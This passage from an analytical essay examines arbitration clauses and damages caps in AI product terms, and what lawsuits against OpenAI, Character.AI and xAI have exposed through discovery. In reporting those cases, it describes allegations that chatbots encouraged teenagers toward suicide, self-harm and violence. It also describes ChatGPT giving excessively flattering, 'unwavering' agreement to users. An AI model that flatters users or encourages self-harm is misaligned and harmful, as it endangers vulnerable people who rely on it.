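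Snap's arbitration clause may explain part of that difference, because Snap could threaten to send each user to arbitration and Facebook could not. But Snap also had a better defense. It said its filters recognized that a face was present without identifying whose it was, while Facebook's software suggested people's names. Even with the clause, Snap faced a class action and paid to settle it.

TikTok dropped its arbitration clause in July 2023, which allows another possible test. Researchers could compare how far adult users' lawsuits got before and after the change, including whether the company had to produce internal records. They would need to interpret the result carefully, because more people were preparing to sue TikTok just as it dropped the clause.

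## What AI product terms say and whether courts enforce them

The arbitration clauses in social media terms mostly did not keep children, schools and state governments out of court. Adults who use AI products have a harder time suing, because they usually accepted the terms themselves and often lost too little to justify an individual suit. How much their disputes can reveal depends on how many AI companies use these clauses and how often judges refuse to enforce them.

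### What 86 sets of terms contain

Newman and Sawicki started from the venture capital firm a16z's 2024 ranking of the fifty most visited generative AI websites and a list of products that a technology law firm's clients wanted to follow. They dropped cloud infrastructure and products sold mainly under private contracts, which left 86 products. Their assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two people read each set.

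Arbitration clauses appear in 47 of the 86 sets of terms (54.7 percent) and class waivers in 44 (51.2 percent). All but three of the waivers come with an arbitration clause. Most arbitration clauses leave some disputes to the courts. Thirty-one allow cases in small claims court, and 28 exempt intellectual property disputes, which the company may well prefer to take to court itself.

The law professor Andrea Boyack studied the online terms of 100 companies in other industries and, according to Newman and Sawicki, found arbitration clauses in 66 percent and class waivers in 65 percent. AI companies seem to use both somewhat less often, though part of the gap could be chance because the samples are small. Nineteen of the AI products send disputes to a forum outside the United States. Many other countries restrict consumer arbitration clauses, so foreign companies may bring the average down.

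Limits on damages are much more common. Seventy-two of the 86 products (83.7 percent) cap what a user can recover. Most of these caps combine a fixed sum, such as $100, with the amount the user paid. Another 24 use only the amount paid, which is zero for a free product. Seven use only a fixed sum, between $50 and $500.

Courts may not enforce these caps in the worst cases. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury. But a plaintiff usually needs internal records to prove that a company acted willfully, and a cap can discourage the lawsuit that would produce those records.

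### Why arbitration stays out of sight without a secrecy clause

Only 13 of the products (15.1 percent) require confidential proceedings, and 12 of those have an arbitration clause. About three-quarters of the arbitration clauses don't require confidentiality. Newman and Sawicki note that arbitration is not generally confidential by default, although some arbitration providers' rules and some state laws make it so. Under many of these terms, a user who wins can tell a reporter about it.

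Most people will never hear of these cases, because there is no public docket and a case becomes known only if someone involved publicizes it. A user has only their own case to publicize, and may accept a settlement that forbids doing so. The company sees every claim but has little reason to announce them.

Many disputes end even earlier. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require a user to try to settle informally, for up to 60 days, before filing for arbitration. If OpenAI refunds the user during that time, the arbitration provider never hears of the complaint. This is good for the user, but if the same fault affected thousands of other people, they don't learn about it.

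Lawyers seem to assume that arbitration is confidential. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a May 2026 article by the law firm FKKS, describes the alternative to a class action against OpenAI as "a confidential arbitration", although OpenAI's terms contain no confidentiality clause.

### How the large chatbot companies differ

The survey gives ChatGPT the same weight as a tool few people have heard of, but most users' rights depend on a handful of companies whose terms differ considerably. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has no arbitration clause, and its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) send disputes to the state and federal courts in San Francisco. xAI, which makes Grok, now operates as SpaceXSI, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) use arbitration only as a backup.

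| Product | Where disputes go | Class waiver | Opting out of arbitration | Many similar claims | Cap on damages (whichever is greater) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Individual arbitration or small claims court | Yes | Within 30 days of opening an account or of a change to the arbitration terms | If similar lawyers file 25 or more within 90 days, arbitrators hear them in batches of up to 50 | $100 or 12 months' fees |
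| Claude (Anthropic) | Courts in San Francisco | No | Not needed | No special rule | $100 or six months' fees |
| Grok (SpaceXSI, formerly xAI) | Courts in two Texas counties, or arbitration if that choice of court is unenforceable | Yes | None | Arbitrators may not combine claims | $100 or the amount paid, with an exception for gross negligence and willful misconduct |

Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant also require individual arbitration, with exceptions for small claims court and intellectual property, according to Newman and Sawicki. Microsoft's *Arbitration forms and instructions* show that on September 30, 2026, the company moved some of its agreements from the American Arbitration Association (AAA) to JAMS, another large arbitration provider. Google took Anthropic's approach, at least in 2024, when its general terms covered the Gemini chatbot and sent disputes to courts in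 California.

Of the three sets of terms with arbitration clauses, Grok's are the most open if a case stays in Texas court, where anyone can read the filings, but the least open if it goes to arbitration. Neither side may then disclose "the existence, content, or results" of the case without the other's consent.

Comparing ChatGPT and Claude could help test whether class-action waivers hide small losses. The two products do similar things, but only ChatGPT's terms bar class actions. If the waivers matter, a larger share of lawsuits over billing or privacy should reach discovery against Anthropic than against OpenAI. The number of suits is a less useful measure because a company with more users will attract more of them. The comparison would also need to exclude children and people who opted out of ChatGPT's clause.

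### Ten months to decide whether a boy had agreed

Character.AI's app lets users talk with invented characters. In December 2024 a Texas mother sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged her autistic teenage son to hurt himself and had told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. In September 2025 she described the case to a Senate subcommittee under the name Jane Doe.

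In *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), A.F. said Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15. She said the company argued that this contract capped its liability at $100. Character.AI told Ars Technica that it had never asserted such a limit in her case.

She could have asked the federal judge to reject the demand for arbitration. But if the judge had done so, the company could have appealed at once, and the Supreme Court held in *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) that the trial court must pause the case until such an appeal is over. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which her lawyers signed, she said the family went to arbitration because it expected a quicker ruling there on whether the clause bound her son.

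According to A.F., Character.AI then delayed paying the arbitrator's fees and insisted on questioning her son under oath while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him. She said the company asked no more than ten minutes of questions. A.F. told the senators that the company "refused to participate" once she had filed for arbitration, but her later answers suggest that it did take part, slowly and in a way that hurt her son.

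The arbitrator ruled that Character.AI couldn't enforce the clause against the boy. By then ten months had passed since the complaint, and the family was only starting its case in court. The plaintiff wrote that the federal district where she had sued is known for quick discovery.

This is one side's account of how the company behaved, but the delay happened whatever anyone's motives were. A clause can therefore delay discovery even when it turns out not to apply. A delay of this length matters more when the company later settles, as Character.AI agreed to do with several families in January 2026.

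### When the sign-up page defeats the clause

Adults can't cancel a contract because of their age, but they may never have agreed to it. California courts sort online agreements by how the user accepts them, as FKKS explains. Some companies treat browsing their website as acceptance of its terms, which judges seldom enforce. Others make the user scroll through the whole text and click "I agree", which is much safer for the company. Between these extremes, many sign-up pages link to the terms with a notice that signing up means accepting them, but don't ask for a separate click.

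Grok had a page of this kind when Devin Rose opened a free account in March 2025. That July he paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version. He alleges that xAI then charged him $30 a month for three more months, about $90 in all, and made canceling so difficult that he couldn't. In June 2026 he sued on behalf of everyone in the United States whose subscription had renewed in this way, and xAI asked the court to send him to arbitration.

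Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) reports that Judge Noël Wise refused to force arbitration on October 22. The notice about the terms was at the very bottom of the screen, well below the sign-up buttons. Rose had clicked the second of four buttons, "Sign up with email", and Wise wrote that after that Rose "had no reason to continue reading." xAI replied that the page was uncluttered and that a reasonable user would see all of it. Wise accepted that a simple page can help, but noted that users in the cases xAI cited had also explicitly acknowledged the terms.

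She relied on an August ruling about the same page. A Grok user named Skaggs had accused xAI of sharing users' queries with Google, Meta and TikTok. His queries had included questions about his health and finances, according to Top Class Actions (2026). xAI wanted to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that the judge refused because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms.

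Rose and Skaggs have the kind of small, widespread complaint that class waivers can be expected to keep out of court, but their cases are still there because of where xAI put a line of text. Neither ruling decided whether xAI had done anything wrong. xAI can immediately appeal the ruling in Rose's case, and an appeal would normally pause the case.

A company can avoid this problem by adding a checkbox. FKKS thinks many don't because an extra step may deter users. If companies start adding checkboxes, these rulings will mostly help people who signed up before the change.

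Five days after the Rose ruling, SpaceXSI updated its terms. The new version applies to both pending and future disputes, although judges are often suspicious of terms that a company changes during a case. If a judge rejects the Texas clause because a user never had proper notice of the terms, the backup arbitration clause should fail for the same reason.

ChatGPT may have a similar problem. In May 2026 a user filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting other companies secretly collect what people typed. He is suing under a law that allows $5,000 for each violation, and he estimates that the class has millions of members. FKKS reports that, under the notice at the bottom of ChatGPT's homepage, users accepted the terms by sending a message. The firm doubts that this is enough to bind users, because they could send a message without looking at the notice. But the pages differ,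 and a judge could find ChatGPT's notice easier to see than Grok's.

Microsoft also failed to force arbitration on a group of ChatGPT users who accused it of undermining OpenAI by making the company use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The judge kept their claims in court but dismissed the proposed class's antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Users who defeat an arbitration clause can still lose much of their case before discovery produces anything.

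### Orders that sent people to arbitration

Courts have enforced arbitration clauses against users of AI products. In August 2023, a federal judge in San Francisco sent to arbitration a proposed class action against Prisma Labs, which makes Lensa, an app that turns selfies into AI portraits. Users in Illinois had accused the company of collecting data about their faces without proper consent. Facebook's users, who faced no such clause, had won a $650 million settlement over the same kind of claim, though the clause isn't the only possible reason the Lensa users did worse.

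Courts can send even a lawsuit over a child's death to private arbitration. The estate of a 16-year-old girl sued the dating app Grindr, and a court ordered arbitration. Law360's *Grindr Says Arbitration Order In Teen Death Suit Was Proper* reports that someone tortured and killed the girl after a man aged 35 had allegedly lured her to his house through Grindr. In June 2026 the estate was trying to undo the order.

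Grindr isn't an AI product in the relevant sense, but its case shows that claims over deaths don't always reach a jury. The deceased's age didn't prevent the order to arbitrate either. In arbitration the estate may still get the company's records, but the public is much less likely to see them.

### People who never agreed to the terms

State attorneys general and people who never agreed to the terms can sue AI companies, just as they sued Meta and Tesla. Authors who accuse an AI company of copying their books usually don't need a user account to sue. If they have one, the terms may still exempt intellectual property disputes.

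Children's claims are less certain to stay in court. OpenAI and SpaceXSI let teenagers use their chatbots from age 13 with a parent's permission, while Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. SpaceXSI's terms also state that a young user's parent accepts the terms along with the child. A parent who never saw them has a good argument that they aren't binding on the parent, but may have to spend months making it, as Jane Doe did.

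In October 2026 a parent filed a proposed nationwide class action for two children in Hawaii, arguing that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law, Bot Mutiny reports. The same month, a Ninth Circuit panel considered whether children had agreed to arbitrate claims that Roblox, a gaming platform, and others ran an illegal gambling business. A website owner in that case wanted a trial on the question, and one judge asked whether he wanted 9-year-olds to testify about entering a contract, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Doubts Kids Agreed To Arb. Roblox Gambling Claims*. The judges sounded skeptical that the children had agreed, but their questions at the hearing don't establish how they will rule.

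If an adult user dies, whether the family must arbitrate a wrongful death claim depends partly on the state. Texas courts generally hold relatives to the deceased's arbitration agreement, because their claim derives from the deceased's rights. Pennsylvania courts treat the claim as the relatives' own, so an agreement they never signed doesn't bind them. Claims over the same chatbot fault could therefore go to arbitration in Texas and to open court in Pennsylvania.

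### What happens when thousands file at once

Users who are bound by arbitration clauses can still put pressure on a company through mass arbitration, in which thousands of them file individual demands. Lawyers filed more than 75,000 demands against Amazon for users of its Echo speakers, alleging that the Alexa voice assistant had recorded people without permission. Amazon faced tens of millions of dollars in arbitration fees, and in 2021 it dropped its arbitration clause. In July 2025 a federal judge in Seattle allowed Alexa users to sue over such recordings as a nationwide class.

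Mass arbitration can lead to discovery in court, even though the arbitrations themselves are private. But it works only if the fees are high enough to put pressure on the company, and companies have since changed their rules. Under OpenAI's terms, 1,000 similar claims from the same lawyers could go to arbitration in 20 batches of 50. Each batch has one arbitrator and one set of fees, so the company would owe 20 sets instead of 1,000.

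Batching claims can make recurring faults easier to find. In the earlier example of bookkeeping software that paid bills twice, 40 arbitrators each saw a single doubled payment. If one law firm filed those 40 claims within 90 days under OpenAI's rules, a single arbitrator would hear them all. The company could not plausibly blame every user for entering the bill twice, and the arbitrator would have a much better reason to order the company to produce its test records. But users who filed on their own might not be included, and the findings would still reach few people outside the case.

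SpaceXSI's backup clause forbids arbitrators to combine claims and requires each arbitrator to be a retired federal judge. Arbitrating a thousand claims under these terms could be very expensive for the company.

Courts may also reject mass arbitration rules that are too one-sided. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's rules, which let decisions in a few test cases control the claims of people who had no say in those cases. The rules also gave users no right to discovery. OpenAI's batches look easier to defend, since each batch gets its own hearing and the terms don't make one batch's result binding on the next.

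Lawyers are already trying mass arbitration over the price of AI features. *Microsoft 365 AI Price Hike Arbitration*, a page on ClassAction.org, recruits customers for claims about the cost of Microsoft's office software. In early 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to its personal plan and raised the US price from about $70 to $100 a year. Microsoft's *Consumer Demand for Arbitration before the American Arbitration Association* (2026) told customers to send $225 with their claim, more than seven times the yearly increase. Microsoft's past terms promised to reimburse this fee in smaller disputes, but a customer would still have to go to a lot of trouble for about $30 a year.

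In October 2025, Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over the price rise, alleging that the company had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million customers. The public can follow that case in open court, whereas an American customer's arbitration will leave little more than an entry in the arbitration provider's data.

### What the published case lists can show

That line exists because of California's disclosure law for arbitration providers. For each consumer case, providers must give the company's name, the general type of dispute, the filing and closing dates, how the case ended, and what the consumer claimed and won. They must also name the arbitrator and report the fees. They update the data every quarter and keep five years of cases available.

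A researcher could use these lists to count claims against AI companies, but would have to combine several. Of the products in Newman and Sawicki's survey, 21 use AAA rules, 11 use JAMS and four use National Arbitration and Mediation, which is also OpenAI's provider. Microsoft's recent cases may be split between AAA and JAMS. The researcher would also need to search for the legal names in the terms, such as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and for companies' former names.

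Even in a complete list, an entry for Microsoft might concern Copilot, an Xbox or a damaged laptop, and a case that settled may show no award. The lists are more useful for spotting a sudden rise in claims. If 200 people filed against the same AI company in one month, a reporter would know to look for them and ask why.

### Proposals to void the clauses

Newman and Sawicki want lawmakers to void certain one-sided terms. They also recommend penalties for using too many of them, because companies often keep unenforceable terms in their contracts, and users who don't know the terms are unenforceable may give up. In her answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Jane Doe supports a ban on forced arbitration in chatbot terms. Such a ban would have spared her family the ten-month delay.

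States can't do much about arbitration on their own. California tried to penalize employers who made workers sign arbitration agreements, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides that law. A state penalty for putting an arbitration clause in a chatbot's terms would probably fail for the same reason. But the act does not protect every term that comes with an arbitration agreement, so a state could more easily ban $100 damages caps, or the one-year deadline that SpaceXSI sets for federal claims, as long as the ban did not single out arbitration.

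Congress could void the arbitration clauses by passing the FAIR Act. The 2023 version failed, and the version its sponsors introduced in 2025 will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless it passes first. A narrower 2022 law already lets people alleging sexual assault or sexual harassment reject arbitration they agreed to in advance, and it may apply to some chatbot cases. Jane Doe, for example, alleged that Character.AI's chatbots sexually exploited her son. It is uncertain whether a chatbot's messages can count as harassment under that law, but a court would decide that rather than an arbitrator.

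## What AI lawsuits have revealed so far

Arbitration clauses have not kept the most serious injury claims against AI companies out of court. By early December 2026, grieving families, injured users, at least ten states, newspapers, authors and Elon Musk had sued OpenAI. The public has learned a good deal from these lawsuits about what ChatGPT wrote to particular people, but much less about what OpenAI knew.

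The reliability of information from these cases depends on its source. A complaint contains untested allegations. A chat log reliably records what a chatbot wrote, but only to one user. Company records can show what employees knew, and witnesses at trial face cross-examination.

| Lawsuits | Public chat logs | Public company records from discovery | Trial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries linked to ChatGPT | Mostly excerpts chosen by each side | Little or none | None yet |
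| States against OpenAI | Examples in complaints | Little or none | None yet |
| Copyright owners against OpenAI | Few, if any, of the millions produced | Some details about deleted books | None yet |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Not at issue | Emails, texts and diary entries | Testimony from spring 2026 |
| Families against Character.AI | Excerpts in complaints | Little or none | None in the settled cases |

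### What the Raines found on their son's phone

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, more than 3,000 pages when printed. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported that the family accused ChatGPT of advising Adam on how to end his life. Their lawyers also said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market, which would require the company's records.

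According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. Readers can't tell from the log whether anyone at OpenAI saw those flags, or what the company had decided to do when one user triggered hundreds of them. In October 2025 the family added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules for conversations about suicide. They didn't need discovery to argue this because OpenAI had published several versions of the rules.

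OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had violated OpenAI's terms of use. Both sides could be describing the same 3,000 pages of transcripts accurately. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity, so outsiders can't check how either side chose its examples.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a great mathematical discovery, gave outsiders his entire chat log. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, tested 200 of the chatbot's messages to Brooks with classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop and publish. The classifiers flagged more than 85 percent of the messages for "unwavering agreement" with the user. OpenAI had a tool that could have caught the problem, but outsiders can't tell from the log whether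 the company was using it.

Some families don't have the chat logs. In August 2025 a former technology worker named Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had posted videos of some of his ChatGPT conversations online. Adams's estate sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had refused to hand over the rest. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a separate lawsuit by Soelberg's estate is also going ahead.

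### A year of injury suits and no trial date

On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI, and they soon asked to have them coordinated with the Raine case. San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) contains their request and the ruling on it. Five of the eight cases concerned deaths, and three concerned delusions or other psychological harm. In all eight, the plaintiffs blamed the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT for harm in or after April 2025.

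The plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to collect terabytes of data. Few families could pay for that on their own. The lawyers also expected to need "complex protective orders", so even the plaintiffs' side was planning for much of the evidence to stay confidential.

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate the cases, which by then numbered twelve. OpenAI had supported the request, while the Raines and the executor of Adams's estate had opposed it. Coordination initially slowed discovery. Murphy paused every case until a new judge took over, and nobody could file a discovery motion in the meantime. The plaintiffs could keep negotiating with OpenAI over incomplete answers to earlier requests, but they couldn't ask a judge to order better ones.

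Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding, known as JCCP 5431. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, who are now suing Microsoft as well. He warned them to work together without undue delay. No trial date or motion by OpenAI to compel arbitration has been publicly reported.

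OpenAI would gain little from a motion to compel arbitration in most of the original eight cases. Raine and Amaurie Lacey, two of the people who died, were minors. California courts generally treat a wrongful death claim as belonging to the relatives, who never accepted ChatGPT's terms. The arbitration clause fits best in the three suits by adults who survived. Even in those suits, OpenAI's chances shrink the longer it litigates, because judges can find that a company has given up its right to arbitrate by defending itself in court first.

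Discovery has also been hard on the plaintiffs. According to Futurism, which cites the *Financial Times*, OpenAI asked the Raines for eulogies, photographs and a list of guests from Adam's memorial services. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". OpenAI may have been looking for witnesses who knew about other causes of his distress, which would be relevant to its defense. But families considering a lawsuit now know that they might face similar requests.

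Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October and expects them to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His lawyers say he had no history of mental illness. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say the chatbot made them psychotic and that they are recovering. These are allegations, and no court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these injuries.

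In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI voluntarily published the best public figures on how common such conversations are. It estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. On a set of deliberately difficult test conversations about self-harm, it judged that an earlier version of GPT-5 had responded as intended 77 percent of the time, and an updated version 91 percent. The user estimate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT failed people in distress, and the test results don't cover GPT-4o, the model in the lawsuits.

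Reporters also obtained information from inside the company before the plaintiffs' lawyers could make any public. In November 2025 the *New York Times* drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that OpenAI had released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, although staff who tried it beforehand thought something was off. OpenAI had withdrawn the update within days and admitted in May that it had discounted those testers' doubts. Millions of people had received the update at once, so users noticed the fault quickly, without a lawsuit. The update can't explain Adam Raine's death, which happened two weeks before its release.

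### What the states can demand

Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in spring 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). He sued the company in June. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that he wants a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails. He accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence.

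On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. The eight states share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. Their examples include encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

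These complaints rely heavily on OpenAI's own publications, including its admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and on warnings from whistleblowers. They seem to contain much less internal material than the 2023 complaint against Meta, which followed a two-year investigation. The allegation that OpenAI rushed its safety testing, for example, will be hard to judge without the test schedules and the messages from the people who set them.

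States have good tools for getting such records. Most state consumer protection laws let an attorney general demand documents and sworn answers before suing, without needing an injured client. In a criminal investigation, prosecutors can also use subpoenas and search warrants. But the public usually doesn't see this material until a state uses it in court, and companies can resist handing it over. California, which sued OpenAI in November, says the company's responses to its subpoenas contained little that wasn't already public.

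With suits in so many state courts, OpenAI may have to argue about secrecy before ten or more judges. The states could agree to share discovery, which would save money, but each judge would still control the documents filed in that court. If one judge refused to seal an important record, it could become public everywhere.

A case can also end before anyone sees the records. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company wants the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI's monitoring records would help show what it could have known, but the plaintiff may never see them if the judge decides the company had no duty to warn.

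### What Musk's lawsuit made public

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and later sued it for abandoning that mission. He could afford years of discovery and, unlike most injured users, had little reason to accept a quiet settlement. The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Axios' *Musk-OpenAI case shows chatbot evidence risk* describes the executives' texts and emails that became public, along with diary entries that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to discuss in court.

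Most of this evidence was about money and control, but some witnesses testified about safety. OpenAI had an internal board that was supposed to review models before release. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified on video that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had said a new model didn't need that review. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had assessed it. She said the release posed no great danger, but skipping the review set a bad precedent.

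Journalists had already reported both episodes, so the trial mainly added sworn testimony. That testimony is fairly good evidence that OpenAI didn't always follow its own release procedures, but it doesn't show that either model went on to harm anyone, or how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers.

Musk lost in May, when the jury found that he had sued too late and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. The testimony and exhibits stayed public, and other plaintiffs have already used them. Copyright owners suing OpenAI in New York learned of Brockman's journal from the Musk case and asked for it too. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows such cases.

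### Why copyright owners got millions of conversations

Copyright owners have obtained far more data from OpenAI than any injured user is known to have received, partly because of the money at stake. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025) explains that a court can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, and the cases involve tens of millions of books and articles. By October 2025 the plaintiffs had obtained internal messages about OpenAI's decision to delete a collection of pirated books. They were also asking for OpenAI's correspondence with lawyers, partly under the crime-fraud exception that Minnesota had used against tobacco companies.

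The *New York Times* and other plaintiffs also wanted ChatGPT logs, to see whether the chatbot was reproducing their work. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with names and other identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. In its December objections, OpenAI (2025) asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overrule her.

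OpenAI argued that the people in these conversations had nothing to do with the case, and that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. The newspapers replied that their lawyers and experts had obeyed the order's confidentiality rules for two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

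On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld Wang's order (National Law Review, 2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his view that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance. He cited the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details and the protective order. OpenAI says it has complied.

A month later the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had another store of logs. Whitford (2026), in *OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US discovery closes*, reported that a judge had told the company to explain quickly what the store contained. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, which would bring the total to 108 million. She also found that a witness OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf was not properly prepared and that his answers had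 frustrated the questioning.

OpenAI's privacy objection deserves more weight than its critics usually give it. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. People tell ChatGPT far more than they type into a search box. But AOL's data was public, whereas the copyright plaintiffs' lawyers and experts can use the ChatGPT logs only for their case. OpenAI says it also prevents them from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant.

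### What 20 million conversations could show

A random sample of this size would show how often ChatGPT makes a particular error, which one parent's chat log can't. If one conversation in 20,000 asked for a child's dose of medicine based on weight, the sample would contain about 1,000 such conversations. If an expert read them all and found that ChatGPT had confused pounds with kilograms in 20, the estimated error rate would be 2 percent. For an error rate *p* among *n* conversations, the margin of error is about 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so the true rate would probably lie between 1 and 3 percent.

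The expert could also estimate how many people had received the wrong dose. National Law Review reports that OpenAI had kept "tens of billions" of logs. If it had 20 billion, the sample would contain one in every thousand, and the 20 errors would imply roughly 20,000 across all the logs.

Finding the errors would be the hard part, because nobody can read 20 million conversations. The expert would need software to pick out suspicious ones. If a failure occurred in one conversation in 100,000, the sample would contain about 200 examples. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, the expert would have to find those examples among about 20,000 false alarms.

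As far as is publicly known, nobody has used the logs in this way. The plaintiffs' experts are looking for copied text, and if they found a series of dangerous doses, the protective order would generally prevent them from telling the public. A regulator or an injured user's lawyer could ask the judge for access. Demanding a new sample from OpenAI might be simpler, since the 20 million conversations predate all the injuries alleged in the original eight ChatGPT suits. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it can't prepare such a sample, since it has already done so once. Anthropic also agreed to produce five million conversations in a copyright case, according to OpenAI.

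Some of the evidence may become public through the parties' motions for summary judgment. In March the parties proposed to finish briefing those motions by November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026). The experts' findings warrant some caution, because in October the plaintiffs withdrew one study after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had paid for it without saying so.

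### Character.AI settles, then goes bankrupt

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In May 2025 the judge allowed Garcia's main claims to proceed and scheduled the trial for November 2026.

Although her case was in open court, Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she still hadn't been allowed to read her son's last messages, because Character.AI called them trade secrets. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, signed by her lawyers, she objected that companies can label what people type as "proprietary data" while users have no real chance to assert their own privacy rights.

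In January 2026 Character.AI and Google told courts that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* notes that Garcia's case ended before the court ruled on whether the chatbot was defective. The settlement spared the families a painful trial, but a trial might have given the public its first detailed look at how Character.AI tested its chatbots on children.

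On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company is looking for a buyer and that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property. The license isn't exclusive, so other bidders can still get the same rights.

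A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, including discovery. People with pending claims, and families who settled but haven't been paid in full, must instead register their claims with the bankruptcy court by a deadline and share whatever money is left with the other creditors. Injury claims can still go to trial in an ordinary federal court, but few claimants will pay for a long investigation of a company that may not be able to pay them. The halt doesn't automatically protect Google or the founders. States can continue suits to enforce their laws, though they can't collect money from the company without the bankruptcy court's involvement.

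Bankruptcy also requires Character.AI to list its recent lawsuits and many of its payments to creditors in filings that are normally public. Creditors can ask the court for permission to question its managers under oath and obtain documents. These inquiries mostly concern money, so they probably won't reveal much about chatbot safety unless someone with an injury claim pursues the subject.

The sale matters more for the safety records. A buyer may want the chatbots and the users' conversations without the lawsuits, and a bankruptcy court can often approve a sale on those terms. If the buyer doesn't take over the old test results and internal messages, the remaining company may soon have no staff to look after them. Someone has to ask before the judge can order the parties to preserve these records and give claimants access.

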